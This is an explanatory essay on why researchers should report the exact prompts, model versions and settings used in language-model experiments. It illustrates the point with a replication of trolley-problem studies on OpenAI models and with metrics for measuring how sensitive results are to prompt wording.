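# Reporting exact prompts in experiments with language models, and why changes of wording alter the results

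## The text a language model receives in an experiment

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers experiment on the models much as psychologists experiment on people. They present a question, a story or a task, record the answer, then change something and compare the results. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including any instructions and examples as well as the question. It is the treatment in the experiment, and small changes in its wording can change the answers, so a reader who has only a rough description of the prompt may be unable to repeat the work.

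Language models have different roles in different experiments. In some, the model itself is being studied. Noel, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions*, tested how well four models could tell which proteins switch which human genes on or off. In others, the model stands in for a person. Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, describe studies that put economic games and moral questions to a model to see whether it would reproduce human behaviour. They also describe studies that use models as annotators, for instance to sort social media posts by whether the language is hateful. The definition of "hateful" in the prompt then serves as the coding manual. Models also grade other models' output, and one study can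 combine these roles. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven chatbot systems and used a smaller model to grade the free-form answers. The grader has its own prompt, and changing that prompt can change the scores even when the answers stay the same.

### Tokens

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer, a fixed procedure that comes with the model, cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed list, which has 201,088 entries for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. Different models cut the same text differently. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn developers moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 that the newer model's tokenizer produces more tokens from the same text.

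The model uses the sequence of tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer sequence. Everything in the sequence enters the computation, including line breaks, and the model receives no other information about what the researcher meant.

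### From messages to a single string

According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to software that many researchers use to run models, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, just as any other language model does. The speakers and turns in a conversation are part of the text the model receives.

A researcher who wants a chat model's moral judgement about a lost wallet might put the question in the user message, which is the text from the person addressing the model. Most chat models also accept a system message, normally written by the developer or experimenter, with instructions that apply to the whole conversation. The software joins the two messages and puts markers between them to show who is speaking.

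| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| What the researcher typed | Is it wrong to keep a wallet found in the street? Answer yes or no. |
| The same request as two messages | In the system slot: "You are taking part in a survey." In the user slot: "Is it wrong to keep a wallet found in the street? Answer yes or no." |
| The rendered prompt | (marker that opens the system message) You are taking part in a survey. (marker that closes it) (marker that opens the user message) Is it wrong to keep a wallet found in the street? Answer yes or no. (marker that closes it) (marker that opens the model's reply) |

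The last row is the rendered prompt, the complete string that the model processes. The markers are special tokens, and each family of models has its own. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same base model but need different markers. Both would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Without the last marker, a model may continue the user's question instead of replying to it.

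Rendering can also add text that the researcher did not type. In OpenAI's example for gpt-oss, the string begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, followed by the date its training data end, the current date and how much reasoning to do. The researcher's own instructions come after this. If the date updates itself, a script that runs on Monday and again on Tuesday sends two different strings. The slot names can also mislead, because the gpt-oss format puts this automatic material in the slot called "system" and puts what most people would call the system message in a slot called "developer". Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* gives a smaller example, in which formatting a short exchange about buying shoes adds an empty block for reasoning.

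With a downloadable model, a researcher can print the rendered prompt and read it. A company that serves its model over the internet usually does not show researchers the rendered prompt. They reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In a forum thread entitled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, developers complain that OpenAI's API inserts a date, and one of them reproduces what looks like a hidden set of default instructions on formatting and tone. OpenAI has not confirmed these reports in the thread, but an outsider has no easy way to rule out such insertions.

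Some models do not accept a system message. Noel and colleagues gave three of their four models a system message that cast the model as a molecular biologist's assistant. The fourth, Gemini 1.0 Pro, does not accept one, and imitating it with extra turns of conversation lowered accuracy. Their comparison of Gemini with the other three models is therefore partly a comparison of different prompts.

### Prompt templates and few-shot examples

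Most experiments use more than one question. A researcher with two hundred acts to test would write a prompt template, which is a prompt with placeholders, such as "Is it wrong to {action}? Answer yes or no." A script would then insert each act in turn. Noel and colleagues published their template, which begins "How does transcription factor {TF} regulate {target} in humans?" and requires one of three words as the answer. (A transcription factor is a protein that controls the activity of genes.) A reader needs both the template and the list of pairs to rebuild every question, because the model receives the text with the placeholders already filled in.

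The researcher might also put solved cases, called few-shot examples, before the wallet question: "Is it wrong to break a promise for fun? Yes. Is it wrong to water a neighbour's plants when asked? No." These show the model what sort of answer the researcher wants, without further training. A prompt with no such examples is called "zero-shot". The researcher can put all the examples in one user message or present them as earlier turns of a conversation, with each "Yes" or "No" in the slot for the model's replies. The rendered prompts differ between these two arrangements, even though the words are the same.

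### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The model's output at each step is a set of probabilities, so something has to pick the next token. The most common method, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes it, is to draw at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

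pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole list of tokens. Say that "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1, and nothing else comes close. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" comes up 73% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. The formula has no value at zero, so software treats zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

A model can give different answers when the same prompt is run more than once. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT and to the corresponding API model, three times each and with web search on and off. The three answers were not all the same for up to 21% of the questions, depending on the condition.

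Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between a model's responses to the same prompt but does not always eliminate it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which engineers sent a large downloadable model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

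The answers can differ because computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of the additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0; if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, which the researcher can't control or see. The resulting shifts in the model's scores are very small and usually don't change the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token then continues a different text. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all thousand answers were identical, but the new software was slower, taking 42 seconds on a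 separate test job that took 26 with the standard software.

How much this matters depends on the probability the model assigns to each token. At temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers are less affected because they contain fewer tokens that could change. Some software also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and Abdurahman and colleagues recommend using one where it works. However, when Noel and colleagues set both a seed and a temperature of zero for GPT-4o, its accuracy still varied between runs.

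*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in models, also gives a statistical argument against temperature zero, taken from earlier work by Miller. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 60% will answer yes in about six runs out of ten at temperature 1, and in every run at temperature zero. Temperature zero therefore hides how close the probabilities were, and it can bias an average over many questions. In Miller's true-or-false example, lowering the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 with no change in the model.

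Researchers can no longer control the temperature of many newer models. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, and their main setting controls how much working they do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning effort is "none", an option GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets a temperature. The reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting an economics exam, checked this by sending the same problem twice at temperature zero. The final answers agreed, but the derivations differed token by token. A methods section that reports "temperature 0" may therefore describe a setting that had no effect.

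### Product names and model snapshots

"We asked ChatGPT" does not identify a model, because ChatGPT is a product and the model behind it varies with the date and the customer. OpenAI (2026) added GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026 only for eligible paid plans, so two people asking the same question on the same day could be using different models. Such changes can alter results. Abdurahman and colleagues describe a test by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51.1% between March and June 2023, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

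A model snapshot is a fixed version that a researcher can request by name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A name without a date may or may not refer to a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the newest dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI also has aliases, and its *Changelog* records that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol.

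A snapshot's behaviour can still change slightly. Anthropic promises that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same for a given name. It does not promise this for the surrounding software, including safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, and says that updates there occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Providers also withdraw snapshots. Wang and colleagues and Encarnación and colleagues tested an API model called gpt-5.3-chat-latest, which OpenAI had said it would shut down on 10 August 2026. The paper by Wang and colleagues appeared the following month.

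### Chat window or API

A researcher can type questions into the chat window that the public uses, or send them through the API, which can keep each question separate. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that every call was independent and contained one system message and one user message, and that the study did not use a web interface. In the chat window, the provider adds material to the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps begin every conversation with a system message from the company, which it revises from time to time and which does not apply to the API. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, add two more differences: memory, which is material carried over from a user's earlier sessions, and safety layers, which can filter or alter what passes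 through them.

A model's behaviour can differ greatly between the chat interface and the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, though the gap was much smaller for ChatGPT-5. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast was asked to score a pseudo-scientific claim. Its scores averaged 75 through the API, with hardly any spread, but thirteen of fifteen runs on the web returned 0.

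The audit by Wang and colleagues gives a better idea of what is typical than those striking cases. They sent identical questions through the API and the chat window within seconds of each other, with memory off and a fresh browser for each trial, and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On one test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4% through the API and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.3%, but in the chat window Sonnet scored 88.3% and Haiku 89.0%. They could not confirm that both routes led to the same snapshot of each model, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves.

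They also tried to make the API results match those from the chat window by putting publicly circulating copies of the providers' system messages before their API questions. The answers became about as inconsistent from run to run as those in the chat window, but the average difference in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4 (larger than the 3.4 figure because it ignores which route did better). The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic publishes one version of its system message for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the versions for other chats private. A researcher who works in the chat window may therefore be unable to report the full prompt, even with a record of everything they typed.

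## Exact prompts and paraphrased summaries: what a summary leaves out

A researcher who sends questions through an API knows every word of the request and can publish it. A verbatim report gives the prompt text exactly as sent, including line breaks and spelling mistakes, and shows which text went into which slot and in what order, so that a reader can rebuild the rendered prompt. It also includes anything the researcher's own software added, which *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, an essay on testing models, counts as part of the prompt. Where a provider adds hidden text, as in a chat window, the researcher can only print what they typed and state that the rest is unknown.

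Papers often print something that resembles a prompt but falls short of this. Take the study of two hundred acts that began with the lost wallet:

| What the paper prints | How it might look | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | "We asked the model whether everyday acts were wrong." | The wording of the question and the answers on offer |
| A representative example | "Is it wrong to keep a wallet found in the street? Answer yes or no." | The other 199 questions |
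| A template without its fillings | "Is it wrong to {action}? Answer yes or no." | The acts, as the script inserted them |
| A translation | An English version of a question the model received in German | The words the model received |

The template and the full list of acts would together make a verbatim report if the paper also printed the system message or stated that there was none.

### Prompts published in another language

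In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025) had two models read scan reports from a German stroke centre and record whether each of ten findings, such as a bleed or a blocked artery, was present. The reports and the prompt were in German. The article prints an English translation of the prompt, identified as such, with placeholders for the scan report, the output format and a guideline on how to treat doubtful cases.

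The study tested the guideline's effect, so only half of the conditions included it in the prompt. On one set of 100 reports, it raised GPT-4o's precision, the share of reported findings that were really there, from 0.83 to 0.95. The template around it stayed the same, so a reader who had only the template would lack the text that raised the precision. Wihl and colleagues do print the guideline, again in English.

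A reader who wants to repeat the study from the article alone must translate all this back into German, and some of the wording could be translated in more than one way. Under the guideline, for example, the model should count "suspicion of" a finding as a yes. The original German might have been "Verdacht auf" or "V. a.", the abbreviation that German doctors often write. The article also links to the scripts that ran the models. If those contain the German text, the article and the scripts together come much closer to a verbatim report, though the patients' scan reports would still be missing.

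Wihl and colleagues doubt that language made much difference. They cite a general-knowledge test on which GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 83.7% in German. However, a model with similar scores in two languages may still get many different questions wrong in each.

*Comparative performance of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Deepseek on endodontic exam questions* (Gürsu Şahin, 2026) does not make clear which prompt the models received with the Turkish questions. The study put 130 questions from Turkey's dental specialty exam to three chatbots, once in Turkish and once in English. The article prints one instruction, in English, which ends "Could you tell me which option is correct and explain why?" The methods section states that the same prompt was used for the Turkish entries, but the discussion states that both prompts and questions appeared in both languages. The Turkish questions therefore followed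 either the English instruction or a Turkish one that the article does not print.

The comparison between languages depends on which it was. On the 100 questions that asked for a single correct statement, ChatGPT-4 got 74 right in English and 63 in Turkish, while DeepSeek-R1 got 77 right in both. If the instruction stayed in English, the Turkish condition was really a mixture of two languages, and some of ChatGPT's lower score might come from the mixture. (None of the three chatbots differed significantly between languages over the whole set, so there may be little to explain.)

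Other experiments suggest that the language of a prompt can affect the answer even when the task does not change. Nguyen and Tieu (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put 68 questions to five models and controlled the languages of the question and the answer separately. Answers in English averaged 428 words after an English prompt and 268 after a Norwegian one. Answers in Norwegian were 41% shorter when the prompt was in English. In both cases, answers were shorter when the two languages differed, and the Turkish exam questions may have involved the same kind of mismatch.

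Translation can also change a model's verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, give the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story in English but sided with them when it read it in Chinese. Li and colleagues varied both the language of the story and the language in which nine models wrote out their reasoning. Over 847 dilemmas, changing only the story's language moved the share of harsh verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, while changing the reasoning language moved it by 7.2 points. An instruction in the system message set the reasoning language, so a paper that left out that instruction would omit the larger of the two influences.

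Sometimes the language of the instructions hardly matters. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), instructions in Chinese, Spanish and English produced translations of news articles of nearly identical quality. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compared English system messages with ones in the language of the question and found only a marginal difference in average accuracy, although accuracy varied more between languages with the English messages. Translating the questions themselves seems riskier. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test built on situations from particular cultures, models scored 36.4% on English translations, 8.08% lower than on the originals. A published translation is therefore sometimes harmless, but readers cannot tell from the translation whether it is.

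### The argument against summaries

The reasoning behind verbatim reports applies to summaries of every kind, and it has three steps:

1. A summary fits many different prompts.
2. Prompts that fit the same summary can give different results.
3. So a summary does not fix what the experiment tested, and nobody can interpret a failed replication that starts from it.

A summary of a prompt fits more than one prompt, because summarising leaves words out. A longer summary fits fewer prompts, but only the prompt's exact wording fits just one.

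Step 2 is an empirical claim about how models behave. It would be false if every prompt that fitted a summary gave the same result, and then nobody would need the exact prompt. The argument only requires results to differ often enough that a reader can't rule out a difference.

A researcher might read a summary of a prompt, write one to match and get a different result. The first result may have been a fluke, the model may have changed since, or the new wording may have made the difference. The researcher could start to separate these explanations by running the original prompt again to see whether the old result comes back, but a summary doesn't give the exact text. A successful replication is easier to interpret because it suggests that the finding holds for at least two wordings, although nobody can tell how much they differed.

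### The trolley problem in several wordings

We can check these steps against data from a study of moral dilemmas and its replication. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) used two well-known cases from philosophy. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, would sacrifice the one to save the five. Deontologists hold that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, even for a good result.

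Pfeffer and colleagues sent each dilemma 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and o1-mini, a reasoning model. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% of runs and o1-mini in 99.2%. On the footbridge dilemma, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT's answers become more utilitarian as its abilities grow, but added that they had not varied the prompts to test whether the responses were consistent.

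Their article includes both a summary of the prompt and the prompt itself, so readers can see what the summary leaves out. According to the summary, they asked the models to "answer the above-described ethical dilemmas" with a yes or no and to report the number of deaths. The prompt only named the dilemmas, but a reader of the summary could reasonably assume that it described the trolley, the siding and the bridge, because the article had just described them. The exact text begins "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and ends by telling the model to "Answer only with Yes or No" and to give the number of deaths.

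Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, could reuse this text because it was in print. In March 2026 he put both dilemmas to four OpenAI models, 1,000 times per model and dilemma, with no system message and the default settings. One was the same GPT-4o snapshot. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used o3-mini and o3 as the reasoning models. He also added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that does not reason before answering.

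On the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered yes in 30.3% of runs and o3-mini in all of them, so the gap Pfeffer and colleagues had found remained. But GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 99.2% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning produces the utilitarian answer.

Nine days later Himmelreich tried other wordings, with 100 runs for each combination of model, dilemma and wording. One version reversed the options to "No or Yes". Another replaced the opening sentence with a description that starts "A runaway trolley is heading toward five people tied to the tracks" but kept the question "Should I pull the lever?" A third used the question "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" A fourth, for the trolley problem only, used "Should you pull the lever?" The first table gives the percentage of yes answers to the trolley problem.

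| Model | Original | Options reversed | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" | "Should you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 | 96 |

The second table does the same for the footbridge dilemma, with the percentage of outright refusals in brackets.

| Model | Original | Options reversed | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
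|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 92 (0) |
| o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 (0) | 53 (0) |
| o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

With 100 runs, chance can move a figure by about ten points either way, far too little to explain the change from 14% to 100%. Given the original wording, GPT-4o answered no in 17% of runs, refused in 21% and discussed the problem without choosing in 48%. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training and argues that a request for advice ("Should I") triggers refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version that describes the scenario also asks "Should I" and drew no refusals. Naming the dilemma without describing it probably contributed, since some of GPT-4o's evasive replies asked which scenario the user meant.

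Suppose Pfeffer and colleagues had published only their summary. A careful replicator could well have described the trolley and the tracks in the prompt, as the summary seems to imply. GPT-4o and o3-mini would both have answered yes every time, and the replicator would have reported no gap between the models. On the footbridge dilemma, the same choice would have had the opposite effect, widening the gap from 2 points under the original wording to 71. Neither result would have shown whether the first study was mistaken.

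### Whether the wordings ask the same question

Himmelreich's description of the reworded prompts as semantically equivalent is too strong for this pair, because an act can be permissible without being advisable. Someone who thinks that a bystander may divert the trolley, though has no duty to, could consistently answer yes to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" but not to "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o-mini's change from 7% to 92% on the footbridge case may likewise reflect compatible answers to two different questions.

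The objection does not apply to the version that describes the scenario, because its question is still "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o's yes answers still rose from 14% to 100%. The description does add facts that the original prompt leaves the model to recall, such as the number of people on each track. But the argument against summaries requires only that one summary fit both prompts, even if they differ in meaning, and "we asked whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem" fits both. Sameness of meaning does matter for the claim that GPT-4o has no consistent moral view, so the contrast between 14% on "Should I" and 99% on "morally permissible" is weak evidence for that claim.

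It is less certain how much of the jump to 100% comes from the description, because the prompts are not fully reported. Himmelreich's supplement has a heading "Full prompt text", but prints only the original prompt in full. The entry for the reversed options gives just the altered words. The entries for the described and "permissible" versions end after "Yes or No", so a reader cannot tell whether these prompts also asked for the number of deaths. If they did not, the described version differs from the original in two ways. The entry for "Should you" contains no instruction on how to answer, so the shift from 14% to 38% may also reflect more than one changed word. Himmelreich promises to release the complete requests when the article is published, which would settle these questions.

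### Repeating a study and testing how far it holds

A sceptic might reply that these omissions matter little, because a sound finding should survive a paraphrase. On this view, a result that depends on the exact wording was perhaps not worth having, and researchers can discover that dependence without the original prompt.

The literature on replication supports part of this view. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about a claim from earlier research. They reject the common idea that replicating a study means repeating its procedure. Under their definition, a study with new wording can be a proper replication if the original claim covers that wording. Pfeffer and colleagues' claim about ChatGPT's ethical stance ought to hold whether a prompt names the trolley problem or describes it. Himmelreich's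 described version was therefore a fair test, and the part of the claim about the trolley problem failed it.

*Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* makes a distinction many researchers use, between direct replication, which follows the original protocol exactly, and conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis by another method. The line between them is not sharp. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* points out that nobody can perform exactly the same study twice, and that even a repeat with the same animals tests whether the result holds at a later time. The two studies need to be the same only in the respects that matter to the claim. Researchers who work with language models can at least easily copy the wording exactly, but animal researchers can't do this with most of an experiment.

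Himmelreich carried out both kinds of replication, which answer different questions. The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models came back when he sent the original text, but disappeared when he described the scenario. Together, these results indicate that the first study found a real effect that does not extend to other wordings. The second result alone would have been equally consistent with an error in the original data. Later researchers therefore need the exact text to tell a narrow finding from a false one, although the sceptic is right that exact repetition can't establish a general claim. Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a precise figure for that prompt only.

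### The same prompt on two dates

Even the exact text of a prompt may not be enough to reproduce a result. GPT-4o answered yes to Himmelreich's original trolley prompt in 30.3% of runs on 5 March 2026, but in only 14% on 14 March, with the same snapshot and settings. Pfeffer and colleagues had got 41.5% from that snapshot.

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because if the true rate had still been 30.3%, a set of 100 runs would contain 14 or fewer yes answers less than once in a thousand tries. The rate was also steady within the first session, staying between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the 1,000 runs. Over the nine days, refusals and unclear answers rose from 49% to 69% of replies. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model. He could not check because he had not recorded the code that OpenAI returns with each response to identify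 the server configuration.

Other studies have found similar changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. One model was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger change in the GPT-4o snapshot that Himmelreich used. An effect that averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, after confirming that the protocol and model identifier were unchanged. A software fault could also have produced eight exact zeros, so this case is less convincing than the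 other two.

A model called by an alias may change between tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 under an alias twice, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) treats the model's version, the date the provider served it and the form of the request as part of the system under study.

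The objection is correct, and a record of the experiment needs a date and a model version as well as a prompt. But the drift is also a reason to publish the exact text, since nobody could have detected it without holding the text constant. If Himmelreich had worked from a summary, he could not have told whether the fall from 41.5% to 30.3% came from the drift or from his own wording.

Drift also affects how the wordings should be compared. Himmelreich ran the original prompt again on 14 March, alongside the new versions, so the 14% and 100% results come from the same day. If he had compared the new versions with the 30.3% from 5 March, he could not have separated the effect of the wording from that of the date.

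## How sensitivity to prompts is measured and how large it is

Himmelreich's trolley results show that rewording a prompt can reverse a model's answer, but they cover only two dilemmas. To find out how common such changes are, researchers ask a model hundreds or thousands of test questions under several prompts and summarize the differences as a number. They use several measures, and one can be zero on data where another is large.

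### Spread, flip rate and agreement

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions twice under prompt A, then once under prompt B, a reworded version of A.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | N | |
| Prompt A | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | N | Y | 8 |
| Prompt A again | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | N | N | 9 |
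| Prompt B | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | N | N | N | Y | N | 8 |

The spread, as Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define it, is the best score minus the worst over a set of prompts:

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ) − minᵢ m(pᵢ)

where m(pᵢ) is the model's score under prompt pᵢ. The model gets eight questions right under A and eight under B, so the spread is 80 − 80 = 0 percentage points.

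The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes between two conditions:

flip rate = (items with different answers) / (all items)

The answers to questions 4, 5, 9 and 10 differ between A and B, so the flip rate is 40%. The spread does not reflect these changes, because two wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong. The flip rate needs no answer key, so it also works for moral questions, which have none. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant, the negative flip rate, which is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Here it is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

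Two sets of answers will agree on some items by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two sets of answers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given the proportions of yes and no in each set. A and B agree on 60% of the questions, and chance would give 50%, so κ is 0.2. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If a model answers yes 90% of the time under both prompts, unrelated answers would still agree on 82% of items. A version called Fleiss' kappa handles more than two prompts.

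The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compares the spread of average scores across prompts with the gap between the best and worst score on each question, averaged over questions. The first can never exceed the second, as the zero spread and 40% flip rate in the table illustrate. They are equal only when the same prompts are best and worst for every question, and the difference between them measures how far a prompt's effect depends on the question. In Sadrieh's tests of four models, this interaction between prompt and question made up 54% of the variability on individual questions, so much of the sensitivity would not appear in a comparison of average scores.

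Measures of this kind count a question as perfectly stable if the model gets it wrong under every prompt, which makes weak models look robust. Sadrieh's thesis therefore adds a score restricted to questions that the model answers correctly under at least one prompt.

### The noise floor

When prompt A was run again, the answer to question 10 changed. The noise floor, which is the flip rate when the identical prompt is rerun, is therefore 10%. The 40% flip rate between A and B includes changes of this kind, which are unrelated to the wording.

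For yes-or-no answers, the two parts can be separated exactly. Let p be the probability that the model answers yes to a question under prompt A, and q the probability under prompt B. If the runs are independent:

- two runs of A differ with probability 2p(1 − p)
- two runs of B differ with probability 2q(1 − q)
- a run of A and a run of B differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², the part of the disagreement due to the change of prompt. If p and q are both 0.6, the wording has no effect, yet the answers will differ 48% of the time. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, they will differ 50% of the time, but 16 of those 50 percentage points come from the wording. Readers need the noise floor as well as the flip rate to tell these cases apart.

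Spread has a similar problem because it includes random variation between runs. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest scores from ten runs of a single prompt will differ by about three points on average.

The noise floor, meaning the variation between runs of the same prompt, can be large. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 old questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, then shuffled the answer options and asked again. For the weakest model, a small one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, 30% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Much of this may be random variation rather than an effect of the order. When Ku ran each question five times without changing anything, the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions. When five answers are not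 unanimous, at least four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so two runs of the same prompt must differ on at least 26% of questions on average. The 26% counts any change of answer, while the 30% counts only changes between right and wrong, so the comparison is not exact. But after shuffling, 150 answers went from right to wrong and 158 went from wrong to right, which is what random variation would produce.

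In the same study, an apparent effect of wording disappeared on a larger set of questions. Another small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% under three different prompts on a newer test of 77 questions, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, its scores were 63%, 62% and 63%.

At temperature zero, answers vary less between runs. If rewording a prompt changes the answer, the change will recur on every run, so the researcher can confidently attribute it to the prompt. But the underlying shift may be tiny, because the answer switches from yes to no even when the probability of yes falls only from 51% to 49%.

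### An index based on probabilities

Changes too small to alter the answer are invisible to all the measures so far. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that detects them. For a set of N prompts with the same intent, where yⱼ is the model's response to prompt xⱼ and Lⱼ is the length of that response in tokens, it is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

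For a set of prompts, ψ is calculated by comparing the probability of a response under the prompt that produced it with its probability under another prompt in the set. The results for every pair are averaged, with those for longer responses scaled down so that length does not dominate. If changing the prompt does not change any response's probability, ψ is zero. POSIX is the average of ψ over many sets of prompts.

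If a model gives the single-token answer "Yes" to two prompts, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other, the flip rate is zero but ψ is 0.41. Unlike accuracy, the index also distinguishes a model that gives the same wrong answer every time from one that gives a different wrong answer to each prompt.

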